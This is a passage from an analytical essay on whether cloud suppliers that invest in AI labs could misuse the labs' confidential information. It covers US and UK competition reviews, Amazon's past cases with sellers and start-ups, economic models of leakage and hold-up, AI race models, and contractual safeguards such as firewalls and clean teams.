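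Section 8 exempts small overlaps, including those where either company's competing sales are less than 2% of its total sales, so the limit is higher for larger companies. Microsoft's revenue was about $198 billion in the year to June 2022, so it could have sold almost $4 billion of products that competed with OpenAI's without making Hoffman's two seats unlawful. It probably sold far less, as the market for large AI models had barely begun. Microsoft's revenue is now about $91 billion a quarter, which would put the limit at roughly $7 billion a year. If the two companies shared a director today, Microsoft's competing sales might well exceed that limit, depending on which of its AI products counted as competing with OpenAI's.

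Section 8 mentions directors and officers but not observers. Musk raised the question of whether it covers observers by claiming in his lawsuit that Hoffman and Templeton had created unlawful links between Microsoft and OpenAI. On 10 January 2025 the FTC and the US Department of Justice filed a joint statement in the case. The agencies took no position on the facts, but argued that a company shouldn't be able to avoid section 8 by sending an observer instead of a director, because an observer can hear the same sensitive information. They also argued that a resignation doesn't automatically end a claim, since the company could make a similar appointment later.

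The agencies' argument fits the law's purpose better than its wording. If the danger is that a competitor hears a board's plans, it matters little whether the listener can vote. But Congress wrote "director or officer", and a court might reasonably leave any change to Congress. The agencies' statement doesn't bind courts, and the judge refused Musk's request for a preliminary injunction that March. A lab and a supplier negotiating an observer seat would still be taking a legal risk, which may help explain why OpenAI stopped having observers.

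US rules on foreign investment can apply to an investor that has access to important unpublished technical information but no board or observer seat. The NVCA contract lists such access, along with either kind of seat, among the rights that can bring a foreign investor's deal under national security review. Section 8 has no equivalent for an investor that only receives reports, so it doesn't cover Microsoft's stakeholder meetings or the weekly revenue figures in the FTC study. Other competition laws could apply if companies used such exchanges to coordinate prices or restrict output.

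Section 8 also doesn't cover personal relationships. Shivon Zilis was a director of OpenAI from 2020 to 2023 while she worked at Neuralink, Musk's brain-implant company, and she has children with Musk. Neuralink doesn't compete with OpenAI, so section 8 didn't forbid her from holding both roles. But Musk founded xAI, a competitor of OpenAI, in the year she left the board.

Zilis has denied passing board information to Musk. She has a stake in the dispute, having joined Musk's lawsuit as a plaintiff in 2024, and her denial would be hard to verify because a conversation at home leaves no record. A close relationship with a competitor is not evidence of a leak, though. A lab can check its directors' outside jobs fairly easily, but it depends largely on their honesty about what they say in private.

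### The UK decisions

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined the same three partnerships as the FTC, but asked whether each was a merger it could investigate. One basis for investigating is that a company has gained material influence over another, which is the ability to affect its policy without controlling it. Material influence can come from a large shareholding, board representation, or a commercial agreement on which the other company depends.

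In September 2024 the CMA decided, because of size rather than influence, that it couldn't investigate Amazon's partnership with Anthropic. Anthropic's UK turnover was below the £70 million threshold then in force, and the two companies' combined share of supply was too small for the partnership to qualify another way. In November 2024 the CMA found that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic.

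Microsoft's case took the longest. The CMA began gathering views in December 2023, soon after Altman's return, and published its decision in March 2025. It found that Microsoft had acquired material influence over OpenAI in 2019 but had not since gained control. A move from influence to control would have counted as a new merger, and without one the CMA had no power to investigate further. It warned that the decision did not mean the partnership was free of competition concerns.

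All three decisions ended at the question of jurisdiction, so none settled whether a supplier could misuse a lab's information. The material influence test can also miss this problem. A supplier that received a lab's revenue figures every Monday but had no say in the lab's decisions would have no material influence, however useful the figures were to its own AI division. A supplier could also have a strong say in a lab's policy through a chip contract while seeing very little of its accounts.

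## Evidence that suppliers use what they learn

A supplier could receive a lab's revenue figures every week and never show them to the people who build the supplier's own models. We therefore need separate evidence to tell whether suppliers exploit what they learn, and it helps to grade that evidence on four ascending levels: access, intent, use and harm.

Access means the supplier can see the information. Intent means someone at the supplier wanted to use it for the supplier's own AI business. Use means the information changed something the supplier did, such as how it trained a model, what it charged or when it launched a product. Harm means the lab lost sales, a technical lead or bargaining power because of it.

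A log showing that a product manager at a cloud company opened a lab's sales figures would prove access. An email in which the manager proposed copying the lab's best-selling product would prove intent, and a product plan that relied on the figures would prove use. To prove harm, the lab would still have to show that it would have sold more if the manager had never seen the figures. Use can also be legitimate, as when a supplier builds on technology it has licensed.

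There is plenty of evidence that suppliers have access to information about the labs. But a cloud company has to keep billing records whether or not it builds models, so the records are not evidence of its intentions.

### What the FTC documents show

Most of the documentary evidence of intent comes from the internal papers that FTC staff quote. The table gives the highest rung that each main paper supports.

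| What the document describes | Highest rung | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| A supplier hoped to "more quickly learn the 'art'" of refining models | Intent | It also wanted to build the lab's models into applications, which any large customer has to learn |
| A supplier planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs | Intent | The contract may have allowed this |
| A respondent warned that suppliers might be "cloning" their partners' research | Access | The writer may have been listing hypothetical risks |
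| A supplier used data on sales of its own and other companies' models in business decisions | Use | The decisions may have been about servers or marketing |
| A supplier's chips improved after a lab advised on their design | Use | The lab agreed to this and wanted better chips |

The company that hoped to learn the "art" said that if it waited for its own models to mature, it might miss the chance to develop the intellectual property needed to build, operate and secure AI applications. It clearly wanted to learn from its partner, but it did not say that it would do so through billing records or telemetry. Engineers can learn a lot by working with a model and the people who made it.

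One supplier planned to train a model on its partner's outputs. It wrote that the data "could both accelerate our development efforts" and help it judge what high-quality training data was worth. Training a model to imitate another's answers is much cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch. OpenAI and Anthropic normally forbid customers to build competing models this way, so a supplier would need special permission. Another supplier was interested in getting its partner's data directly. FTC staff don't say whether either company went ahead.

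Staff attribute the warning about cloning only to "a respondent". It could have come from a lab that feared being copied, or from someone at a supplier who knew that the company was in a position to copy its partner. In either case, the warning doesn't show that any supplier copied a lab.

The document about sales data is the only one in the table that puts a supplier's hosting records on the use rung. Staff cite a table headed "Revenue by Service" that compares income from different sources. A host that saw another company's model outselling its own might build something similar. It might equally buy more servers to run the popular model. Staff also raise the possibility that the host would give up on its own model, which would leave the lab with less competition.

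Some of the papers contain evidence against copying. Executives at one supplier agreed in a meeting that "double-spend[ing]" on generative AI made no sense when they had already invested in a lab. A company would have had little use for its partner's secrets as long as it planned to rely on the partner's models.

None of the papers shows that a supplier harmed a lab by using what it had learned from that lab. One supplier recorded that a lab it supplied "continues to feel competitive threat from" the supplier, but a lab can feel threatened by a large competitor that has learned nothing from it.

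### Why a leak would be hard to prove

The public version of the FTC report doesn't show billing records or telemetry reaching a team building a competing model. The documents end in September 2024, so they can't show whether this happened in 2025 or 2026. Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft alleged improper links between competitors, but the alleged links were through board members and an observer.

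A lab would struggle to discover such a leak. The supplier holds the records of who opened the lab's data, so the lab would need a whistleblower, a court order or a regulator to obtain them. A spoken leak might leave no record, since an engineer could simply mention over lunch that a lab had just doubled its order for chips. Even a lab with good evidence might settle privately rather than sue the company that runs its models.

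If a supplier released a product shortly before a lab did, the timing would prove little about whether the supplier had used what it learned from the lab. Suppose a lab releases six products in a year, at least a week apart, and its supplier releases six on random dates. The weeks before the lab's launches cover 42 of the year's 365 days, so each of the supplier's releases has an 88.5% chance of falling outside them. The chance that all six do is 0.885^6, or about 48%, which leaves about a 52% chance that at least one falls in the week before a lab launch by coincidence. Real companies also time releases around the same conferences, which makes coincidences more likely.

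An outsider also could not easily trace an idea from one model to another, because hiring, published research and a company's own experiments can all produce the same improvement as a leak. Amazon announced its Nova models in December 2024, more than a year after it first invested in Anthropic, but it had also hired the chief executive of Adept, another AI start-up, in June 2024 to run one of its AI units. Google brought in the head of Character.ai that August, and he became one of three people leading work on the next Gemini.

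Company accounts are unlikely to help either. US listing documents have sections on a company's dealings with related parties, such as its largest shareholders. Cape Fear Advisors points out that Anthropic defines these parties by their voting shares, so Amazon and Google, which hold non-voting shares, are not covered. Even if they were, these sections report transactions and would not normally mention that a supplier's employee had looked at a lab's data.

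### Amazon and its marketplace sellers

Amazon is a well-documented example of a platform using data about its independent sellers to compete with them. In April 2020 The Wall Street Journal reported that staff developing Amazon's own-brand products had looked at individual sellers' sales. The report was based on internal documents and interviews with more than 20 former employees.

One of those sellers was Fortem, a four-person company in Brooklyn that made an organiser for car boots. An Amazon employee obtained a detailed report on a year of the product's sales, and Amazon later launched three similar organisers. Amazon said it prohibited staff from using non-public data about individual sellers to decide which own-brand products to launch, and that it would investigate. That July, Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, told Congress he couldn't guarantee that the policy "has never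 been violated".

Amazon's policy let staff use combined figures for several sellers, but Fortem accounted for almost all the sales in the report, so the total revealed nearly as much as Fortem's own figures would have. AI labs face the same problem because there are so few of them. If Claude made up 90% of a cloud platform's sales of outside models, anyone who saw the total for those sales could closely estimate Claude's share.

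In November 2020, after examining more than 80 million transactions, the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, reached the preliminary view that Amazon fed sellers' non-public data into automated systems that its retail business used to decide what to sell and at what price. Such systems would let employees act on a seller's data without looking at it. Amazon disputed the allegations. In December 2022 the Commission accepted a binding promise from Amazon not to use such data in its competing retail business, and closed the case without a final decision on whether Amazon had broken the law.

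Politico reported in 2021 that an internal Amazon audit from 2015 had found about 4,700 employees with unauthorised access to seller data. The audit identified one case in which an employee had used the access to improve sales. The true number of cases could have been higher, because auditors can find unauthorised access in a list of permissions, but use is harder to trace.

Even in retail, some apparent copying needs no private data. *Competing with Complementors*, a 2018 study by Feng Zhu and Qihong Liu, tracked more than 160,000 products that independent sellers offered on Amazon. Within ten months Amazon had begun selling about 3% of them itself, favouring those that were popular and well rated, which anyone could have seen on the site. The affected sellers then became less inclined to expand on Amazon, so they were worse off whether or not Amazon had looked at their private figures.

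The marketplace cases therefore show that the information was used, and that a written policy can fail to prevent this. They are more relevant to AI labs' commercial information than to their technical secrets. Amazon could send a car organiser to a factory and have it copied. A cloud company that sees Claude selling well learns which customers to pursue and what they will pay, but not how to build Claude. A lab also has far more bargaining power than Fortem, a four-person company, and can demand audits that Fortem could not.

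### Start-ups that took Amazon's money

Amazon's investments in other start-ups resemble its position in Anthropic more closely. In July 2020 The Wall Street Journal spoke to more than two dozen entrepreneurs, investors and advisers, and several said Amazon had launched competing products after investing in a start-up or discussing a deal with it.

In 2016 Amazon's venture fund invested in DefinedCrowd, a start-up that supplied data for training AI, and gained access to its finances and other confidential information. About four years later Amazon's cloud business launched a service that DefinedCrowd's founder, Daniela Braga, considered very similar. She then limited what Amazon could see. Also in 2016, Amazon invested in Nucleus, a start-up that made a home video intercom. The next year Amazon launched the Echo Show, a speaker with a screen and video calling. Nucleus complained, and Amazon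 reportedly paid it $5 million to settle without admitting wrongdoing.

Amazon said that it didn't use confidential information from start-ups to build competing products. In both cases, Amazon had access to a start-up's information and later released a similar product, but that it used the information can only be inferred. The fund that gave Amazon access chose start-ups in fields that interested Amazon, so some overlap was likely even if nobody shared anything. Amazon's cloud customers needed tools for labelling data, and a video screen was an obvious next step for a company that already sold voice-controlled speakers. The Journal's sources may also have been unrepresentative, since founders who were happy with Amazon had less reason to talk to a reporter.

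### Studies of shared investors and banks

Researchers can rarely observe a leak directly, so they look for its effects on what companies do or achieve. *Exposed*, a 2015 paper by Emily Pahnke, Rory McDonald, Dan Wang and Benjamin Hallen, comes closest to measuring harm. It covers every relationship over 22 years between venture capital investors and start-ups that made devices for minimally invasive surgery.

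Start-ups innovated less when they shared an investor with a competitor, and the size of the effect depended on how much opportunity and motive the investor had to pass on information. That dependence would be hard to explain if the only cause were that weak start-ups end up with investors who also back their competitors.

A cloud company has a stronger motive than those investors because it owns the competing business outright, and it doesn't have to pass information to another company. But a leak may do less harm to an AI lab than to a surgical start-up, which might depend on a single device and lose its lead through one disclosure. A lab releases new models several times a year, and part of its advantage comes from having enough chips, which a leak can't give to a rival.

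Gary Dushnitsky and Myles Shaver studied fear of leakage in 2009, using 1,646 start-ups funded during the 1990s. They compared industries where patents protect inventions well with industries where they offer little protection. Established companies were less likely to invest in start-ups from their own industry when protection was weak, and more likely to when it was strong. The likely reason is that founders won't show an unprotected invention to a company that could copy it.

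Labs mostly keep their training methods secret instead of patenting them, so this result would lead us to expect few investments by rivals. But Microsoft, Amazon and Google invested billions. *Swimming with Sharks*, a 2008 study by Riitta Katila, Jeff Rosenberger and Kathleen Eisenhardt, helps explain why. It covers investments by established companies in five US technology industries over 25 years. When young companies needed money or manufacturing that only established companies could offer, they accepted investors who might steal from them. They also did so when they could protect themselves by keeping secrets or waiting until their technology was more mature.

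Computing power plays the role for AI labs that manufacturing played for the companies in the study. Secrecy is harder for labs than it was for those companies, because a lab's work runs on its supplier's machines. The study therefore suggests that labs may have taken rivals' money even though they feared leaks, so their willingness to sign doesn't prove that they felt safe.

A 2010 study by John Asker and Alexander Ljungqvist found that US companies tended to avoid investment banks that already served a rival. Such banks learn a client's plans while arranging its sales of shares or bonds. Companies avoided sharing a bank mainly in industries where each company's best move depends closely on what its rivals do. Several AI labs compete this way over prices and release dates. But a company that rejects one bank can usually find another, while very few suppliers could run a leading lab's models.

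Song Ma's *The Life Cycle of Corporate Venture Capital* (2020) found that US companies tended to set up venture funds after their own innovation had declined, and to invest in start-ups working on similar technology. Their innovation then recovered, and they often closed the funds. This closely resembles the approach of the supplier in the FTC study that saw its partnerships as a step towards a model of its own. Ma's findings are strong evidence that companies use what they learn from their investments, though a start-up may have agreed to teach its investor and been well paid for it.

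### How companies act when they fear a leak

AI companies have stopped using suppliers without proof that their information was misused. In June 2025 Meta, which trains its own models, agreed to pay about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepared training data for many labs. A lab's orders for training data show what it is trying to teach its next model. Within days, the press reported that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to move its work to other suppliers. OpenAI also stopped working with Scale, though it said it had already begun to end the relationship. Scale promised to protect its customers' data from Meta.

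OpenAI faced a similar problem with Microsoft that year, when it tried to buy Windsurf, a maker of AI coding tools, for about $3 billion. Microsoft's licence would have given it access to Windsurf's technology, and Microsoft sells a competing tool, GitHub Copilot. According to press reports, OpenAI did not want Microsoft to get that access, and the disagreement was part of why the deal failed.

Some large customers of the labs have begun to limit which AI models their employees may use and for which tasks, because they fear that labs will train on their intellectual property. The Information reported this in September 2026, and Tom's Hardware relayed it in *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns*. The worry grew after Anthropic changed its policy in June to let it retain customers' data from Fable, its flagship model. Anthropic says it retains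 the data only to check for misuse.

The report concerns information that labs collect from their customers, so it isn't evidence of what cloud companies do with labs' data, but the two cases are closely parallel. OpenAI and Anthropic say that by default they don't train on data from customers with certain business contracts, but both collect metadata (records of how customers use the service). Tom's Hardware quotes OpenAI as saying that it does this only "to better understand how our services are used", and cloud companies give much the same reason for analysing labs' usage. Nvidia, which supplies the labs, is among the companies named as imposing limits. Its caution about the labs' assurances suggests that labs also have reason to want more than assurances from their own suppliers.

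Anthropic's prospectus warns about suppliers that compete with it, but this is one of many warnings. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that nearly a third of the document is about risks. Mowshowitz calls most of the text in such filings "repetitious boilerplate" but says some parts still matter.

The warning about suppliers is more specific than most boilerplate, because it describes the several roles that Amazon, Google and Microsoft each play. It also describes the risk as something that "may" happen. In a 2021 case about a software flaw at Google, a US federal appeals court ruled that a company can mislead investors by presenting a risk as hypothetical when it has already happened. If Anthropic had known of a serious leak in October 2026, its lawyers would probably have advised against the word "may". Anthropic could still have missed a leak, or thought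 one too small to mention.

Anthropic's growing contracts with SpaceX suggest that it finds the risk acceptable. Its plan to arrange its own data centres would hide some of its usage from competitors, but a company that expects to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on computing has ample reason to want them anyway.

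## When a supplier gains from using a lab's information

A large shareholding gives a supplier a reason to protect a lab's information, but doesn't guarantee that it will. If a leak cut Anthropic's value by 1%, Amazon's $161 billion stake would lose about $1.6 billion. But Amazon would bear only about 15% of the total loss, and it would keep everything its own AI business gained.

### What a shareholding deters

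The following calculation is an illustration, and its numbers are not estimates for any real company. Suppose a lab has a new training method that is worth V = 100 as long as nobody else has it. If the supplier's AI division copies the method, the lab keeps a fraction a = 0.4 of that value and loses the other 60. The supplier owns s = 14% of the lab, so its shares lose 0.14 × 60 = 8.4. The lab may also take its business elsewhere, which would cost the supplier M, the profit it expected from selling the lab computing. If G is what the supplier's AI division gains, copying pays when:

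G > s(1 − a)V + M

With these numbers, G has to exceed 8.4 + M. If the method is worth 40 to the supplier, as it still is to the lab, the supplier gains almost five times what it loses on its shares, even though copying reduces the method's combined value to the two companies from 100 to 80. A 27% stake, like Microsoft's in OpenAI, would raise the loss on the shares to only 16.2. The supplier would have to own more than two-thirds of the lab for the shares alone to deter copying.

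Most of a supplier's restraint therefore has to come from M. SpaceX has no reported stake in Anthropic, so its s is zero, but Anthropic provides about a third of SpaceX's revenue. M should also include the profit from other customers who might leave after hearing of a leak. For a large cloud company, these customers include banks and governments as well as labs.

A supplier loses most of M only if somebody finds out. Suppose M is 100 and the chance of discovery is 10%. The expected loss of business is then 10. Adding the 8.4 lost on the shares brings the total to 18.4, still far less than a gain of 40. Copying would remain profitable until the chance of discovery reached about 32%. Even if a lab discovered the copying, it might stay if it had a long contract and few alternatives.

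The formula also treats the supplier as a single decision-maker. An engineer whose bonus depends on the supplier's own model may care little about the company's stake in the lab or its cloud profits. A leak could therefore benefit the person responsible even if the company lost more than it gained.

### How fear of a leak affects the lab

The lab has to decide whether to develop the method before it knows if anyone will copy it. Let k be the cost of development and p the probability of a leak. The method is worth 100 if it stays secret and 40 if it leaks, so on average it is worth V − p(1 − a)V. The lab invests only if this is more than k, which means:

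p < (V − k) / ((1 − a)V)

If k = 80, the limit is 20 ÷ 60, or one third. The limit depends heavily on the cost:

| Development cost | Profit if nothing leaks | Highest leak probability at which the lab still invests |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 70 | Any, because even a copied method is worth 40 |
| 50 | 50 | 83% |
| 80 | 20 | 33% |
| 95 | 5 | 8% |

Fear of leakage therefore matters most for expensive projects with thin profit margins. A lab would go ahead with a cheap project even if it knew its supplier would copy the result.

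The lab has to act on its estimate of p. If it thinks a leak is 40% likely, it will drop the project that costs 80, even if the supplier would never have leaked anything. The supplier then loses its 14% share of the profit of 20, which is 2.8, and whatever it would have earned from selling the computing. An honest supplier therefore has a reason to pay for safeguards that the lab can check. In practice, the lab might instead move the sensitive work to another supplier, or release the product sooner so that secrecy mattered less. Either would probably cost less than abandoning the project.

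### When the fear alone is enough

*Vertical Integration as a Source of Hold-up* (Allain, Chambolle and Rey, 2015) contains the best-developed economic model of this problem. In the model, two competing producers must invest before they sign a contract with either of two suppliers. While both suppliers are independent, they compete to serve the producers at cost and gain nothing by giving poor service. If one supplier merges with a producer, the merged company benefits from serving the other producer badly, for example by leaking its secrets, and no contract can fully rule this out.

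Suppose the remaining producer is the lab above, with a method worth 100 if kept secret or 40 to each company if copied. The merged supplier gains 40 by copying, so it could offer the lab a discount of up to 40, which would leave the lab with 80. The independent supplier can therefore charge 20 above cost and still win the lab's business. The lab ends up 20 worse off even though nobody copies its method. Economists use the term hold-up for cases like this, where a trading partner can demand part of the return on an investment once a company has made it.

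A lab that foresees the extra charge will invest less. In one version of the model, each producer may make a discovery. If each has a 50% chance, and the discovery is worth 100 to a sole discoverer or 40 to each producer if both make it, a producer will spend up to 35 on the attempt when the suppliers are independent. After the merger, the remaining producer will spend only up to 30, so a project costing 32 would no longer go ahead. Consumers lose because, in this model, they benefit most when both producers innovate.

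The danger can be greater when the merged company gains less from copying. If it gained only 10, it could offer the lab no more than 40 + 10 = 50, and the independent supplier could then charge up to 50 above cost. The merged company would still copy given the chance, because any gain makes copying worthwhile when there is no penalty.

Penalties help only if somebody can prove the leak. Allain and colleagues consider a rule that limits compensation to the customer's actual loss. In the example, the lab loses 60 and the supplier gains 40, so under this rule the supplier would expect to lose by copying only if the chance of proof exceeded two-thirds.

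Very similar concerns arose in a real merger in 2008, when TomTom, which made satellite navigation devices, bought Tele Atlas, one of two main suppliers of digital maps. Competing device makers had been telling Tele Atlas their expected sales and product plans, partly to negotiate better prices and partly to make sure new features worked with its maps. They feared that TomTom would use this information to act first, and that they would then depend on the other map supplier, NAVTEQ. The European Commission allowed the merger, concluding that the confidentiality problems were unlikely to harm competition significantly, partly because Tele Atlas could keep its existing firewalls and confidentiality agreements. The case confirms that customers have this fear, but it doesn't show that they invested less because of it.

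Experimental evidence also partly supports the model. In *Vertical integration as a source of hold-up*, Allain, Chambolle and colleagues (2017) had people play the companies and found that a merger did create hold-up problems. The merger also led to more behaviour that the theory didn't predict, which they attribute to limits on people's reasoning and to concern for others.

### How well the model fits AI labs

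In the basic model, a lab can always turn to an independent supplier, but the largest suppliers of computing to AI labs all build AI models of their own. Allain and colleagues also consider a case where there are more producers than suppliers and each supplier has been bought by a producer. The remaining producers then get poor service from every supplier, and they get no discount to make up for it because no supplier has to compete with a trustworthy one. AI labs are in a somewhat better position because they can rent from smaller cloud companies that don't sell a competing model, although these companies may not have enough capacity for a leading lab.

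A lab can also take over more of the supply itself, as Anthropic plans to do with its own data centres. In *Vertical Integration, Secrecy, and High-Tech Industries*, Barrera and Waldman (2019) argue that keeping information secret is an important and mostly neglected reason for high-tech companies to do this.

Two other assumptions fit less well. Labs often sign contracts years before they train the models that will use the capacity, while the producers in the model invest first and negotiate later. An earlier paper, *Vertical Integration, Information and Foreclosure* (Allain, Chambolle and Rey, 2011), finds that fixed payments agreed in advance would remove the effect on investment. But a customer that is short of cash, as many labs are, may have to pay out of later profits, which brings part of the problem back.

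The model also leaves out suppliers that own shares in the company they might harm. It does allow a supplier to own part of that company's competitor, as the Israeli bank Leumi did in 2003, when it owned 20% of a company bidding for a supermarket chain. The chief executive of a rival bidder later said that fear of a leak had stopped his company from asking Leumi for finance, which left it dependent on the country's other main bank. Amazon and Google own shares in Anthropic, which gives them some reason for restraint that Leumi didn't have.

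The models differ on whether a supplier would want a reputation for keeping secrets. In the 2011 paper, a merged supplier may invest in the ability to copy its customers so that they fear being copied and do less research. An independent supplier never does so, because it would only lose business. The result can reverse when the merged supplier is much better than its competitors and earns good profits from serving the other producers. Its owners may then prefer to split the company so that customers will trust the supplier again. Allain and colleagues cite General Motors, which said in 1999 that it was making its parts subsidiary, Delphi, independent partly because other car makers were reluctant to buy from it.

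The AI suppliers are probably more like General Motors than like the merged company that wants to be feared, because they would lose much of their income from the labs if the labs did less research.

### When a leak could benefit consumers

When a supplier uses a lab's information, the lab may lose while others benefit. Hughes and Kao (2001), in *Vertical Integration and Proprietary Information Transfers*, study competing producers that reveal private information by buying from the same supplier. If that supplier merges with one of them, the others may lose their information advantage. But Hughes and Kao find that banning the merged company from passing the information on may reduce both consumers' benefit and total welfare.

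In their model, as Allain and colleagues summarise it, the merged supplier is more efficient than its competitors and learns about demand from a customer. It passes this information to its own producer, which then competes more strongly, so the supplier must charge the customer less to keep it. For instance, if other suppliers would charge a lab 100 for computing and the lab expects the leak to cost it 8, the merged supplier can charge at most 92. With a firewall, it could charge 100.

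Labs receive discounts from the suppliers that invest in them, but the public evidence doesn't show whether these discounts are even partly payment for information. A lab would also have to know about a leak in advance to be compensated for it, so a lab that wrongly trusted its supplier would get no discount for the leak.

Hughes and Kao's result concerns information about the market, but an AI lab may be more worried about its research. Milliou (2004), in *Vertical Integration and R&D Information Flow*, considers a company that owns the only supplier and competes with a producer that has to buy from that supplier. Both companies do research to reduce their costs, and the supplier passes the independent producer's results to its parent. The parent then innovates, produces and earns more, while the independent producer innovates, produces and earns less. A firewall reverses these effects,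 but it usually lowers total welfare. A discovery that reduces two companies' costs is worth more to society than one that reduces only one company's, and this can outweigh the independent producer's weaker incentive to innovate when its results are shared.

Milliou finds that firewalls do raise welfare in the exceptional case where a lot of information leaks, the products are close substitutes and research is very expensive. Developing a leading AI model costs billions of dollars, and many customers can switch between labs' models quite easily. Whether a lot of information leaks is unknown, but if it does, AI might well be such a case. The comparison is rough, because Milliou's independent producer can't buy from another supplier and its research only reduces costs.

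Allain and colleagues view leaks less favourably because the producer in their paper can go to another supplier. It does so whenever it fears a leak, so the merged company never receives the information, society never benefits from its being shared, and only the discouragement remains.

### Orders that give a lab away

Competitors can also infer a lab's plans from its orders, even if nobody passes on a document. *Information Sharing in a Supply Chain with Horizontal Competition* (Li, 2002) models one manufacturer that supplies many competing retailers. Each retailer has some private information and chooses how much to sell, and the price falls as total sales rise. When a retailer shares its information with the manufacturer, competitors may infer it from how the manufacturer and the retailer then behave.

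Whether this leakage hurts the retailer depends on the information. If competitors learn that demand is strong, they sell more too, which lowers the price. But if they learn that a retailer has low costs, they expect it to sell a lot and so sell less themselves. Li therefore finds that leakage discourages retailers from sharing information about demand but encourages them to share their costs. In both cases, retailers also have a reason not to share, because the manufacturer can use the information to set a better price for itself. They may still be willing to sell the information if the manufacturer pays enough.

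By the same reasoning, a lab might want competitors to know that it had secured a large amount of cheap computing, but not that a new product had suddenly become popular. That could be one reason to announce capacity deals. But labs also compete on price and quality, and in such markets a company that learns a rival has low costs may cut its own prices.

A company may distort its orders to hide its plans. *Strategic Information Management Under Leakage in a Supply Chain* (Anand and Goyal, 2009) shows this with a model of two competitors that share a supplier. Only one company knows how strong demand will be, and the other may learn this from the size of the first company's order. Suppose a lab needs 150,000 chips if demand is strong and 100,000 if it is weak. If the lab always orders 100,000, its competitor learns nothing, but the lab is 50,000 chips short whenever demand is strong. Anand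 and Goyal find that such losses can be so large that a company would rather not know how strong demand will be, even if the information were free.

That result calls for some caution because *Comment on “Strategic Information Management Under Leakage in a Supply Chain”* identifies errors in the analysis of cases where the informed company orders the same amount whatever the demand. It also shows that these cases fail a standard test of whether the uninformed company's beliefs are reasonable, although the original paper claimed they passed. Hiding demand this way would also seriously hurt a lab when chips are scarce, so it might prefer to divide its orders among several suppliers.

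### Whether knowing a rival's progress makes AI development riskier

Information about a competitor's progress could also affect how much care AI developers take. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model several teams trying to build the first extremely powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety work slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's AI causes a disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level. A disaster is equally bad for every team.

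Suppose two teams each care only about winning safely themselves. If the leader knows it is 0.1 ahead, it won't choose a safety level above 0.1, because the other team could then overtake it by dropping all its precautions. This makes the probability of disaster 90%. If the leader knows it is 0.7 ahead, it can choose a much higher safety level without being overtaken, and the probability falls to 30%.

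Now suppose each team's capability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If neither team knows its own capability or the other's, each does best with a safety level of 0.5, and the probability of disaster is 50%. If both capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals its lead, which averages one third, and the probability of disaster rises to about 67%. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman conclude that the danger grows as teams know more about each other and themselves.

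In this example, however, all of the increase comes from teams learning their own capability. When each team knows its own capability but not its rival's, the average probability of disaster is already 67%. If teams also learn their rival's capability, close races become more dangerous and uneven ones safer, and the two effects cancel out. Real labs know a good deal about their own models, so the case where each team knows only its own capability is the more realistic starting point for judging the effect of a leak.

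The results also depend on how much each team minds losing. A team that would be half as pleased by a rival's safe success as by its own has less reason to gamble, and if it leads by 0.1, it can maintain a safety level of 0.2. The race is more dangerous when there are more teams or when cutting corners matters more than skill in developing the technology.

In *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager disagree with the earlier conclusion. They find that a team may become more careful if it learns its rival is far away and less careful if it learns its rival is close. But when a small lead is very likely to decide the race, they find it is safer for everyone's capabilities to be public than for each team to know only its own.

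In both models, every team gets the same kind of information, but a supplier can learn about a lab while the lab learns little about the supplier. If the supplier found that its own AI team was well ahead, it could spend longer on testing with little risk of losing its lead. If it found that the lab was slightly ahead, it might be tempted to test less, and the lab wouldn't know that the race had become more dangerous.

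## Contracts, firewalls and separate teams

Safeguards can stop a supplier's AI developers from getting a lab's information, or make it more likely that someone notices if they do. Encryption protects some of this information, but somebody at the supplier has to read a capacity forecast or a set of accounts, so protecting these depends on rules for the supplier's staff.

### How the safeguards work

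In the earlier example, a lab tells a cloud company how many chips it will need next spring. A confidentiality clause bars the company from sharing this forecast with outsiders, but its own AI division may not count as an outsider. A limited-use clause lists what the company may do with the forecast, such as build the capacity and bill for it. A firewall turns that list into rules about who can open which files, so data-centre planners can read the forecast but model developers can't.

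If the company is also thinking of investing more in the lab, it can appoint a clean team, a small group cleared to see sensitive data. The team might study the lab's accounts and tell executives only whether the lab can afford its contract. Executives whose jobs create a conflict of interest can also recuse themselves from the decision.

| Safeguard | What it blocks | Who checks it | How it fails |
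|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality clause | Telling outsiders | The lab, if it hears of a leak | The supplier's own divisions may still share |
| Limited-use clause | Any use not on the list | The lab, which can't see the supplier's internal decisions | A purpose such as "improving the service" covers too much |
| Firewall | Certain staff opening certain files | Compliance staff or an outside monitor | People talk, change jobs or manage both sides |
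| Clean team | Decision-makers seeing the raw figures | Usually lawyers, who approve its reports | The reports give too much detail, or members return to a competing team |
| Recusal | A conflicted person joining a decision | Whoever chairs the meeting | The person has already read the papers, or hears about the meeting later |
| Access logs | Nothing directly, but they discourage snooping | The supplier's security staff | A conversation leaves no entry |
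| Audits | Nothing directly, but they can uncover a breach | An independent auditor or a regulator | The auditor can tell who opened a file but not how they used it |
| Penalties | Misuse that would otherwise pay | A court or arbitrator | Nobody can prove the breach |

The less likely a breach is to be discovered, the larger the penalty needed to deter it. In the earlier example, a supplier gained 40 by copying a lab's method, lost 8.4 on its shares and stood to lose another 100 in business if the lab found out. With a 10% chance of discovery, a contract would need a penalty of 216 to make copying unprofitable. If audits raised the chance to 25%, a penalty of about 26 would be enough. US courts generally refuse to enforce a penalty far larger than the likely loss, which was 60 in the example. A lab would therefore do better to negotiate for audits than for a very large penalty.

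### The claim that separate teams made the deals

Cloud companies' standard terms restrict employees' access to customers' code and data but give the companies more freedom to use billing and usage records. The companies have said much less publicly about what separates their cloud staff from their AI developers.

At least one company in the FTC study said publicly that its investment in a lab was separate from the lab's commitment to spend on its cloud, explaining that different teams decided on the investment and negotiated the cloud contract. But FTC staff found documents suggesting that several of the companies may have viewed the investments and cloud commitments as linked. One cloud company listed the chance of a large cloud commitment first among its strategic reasons for a partnership.

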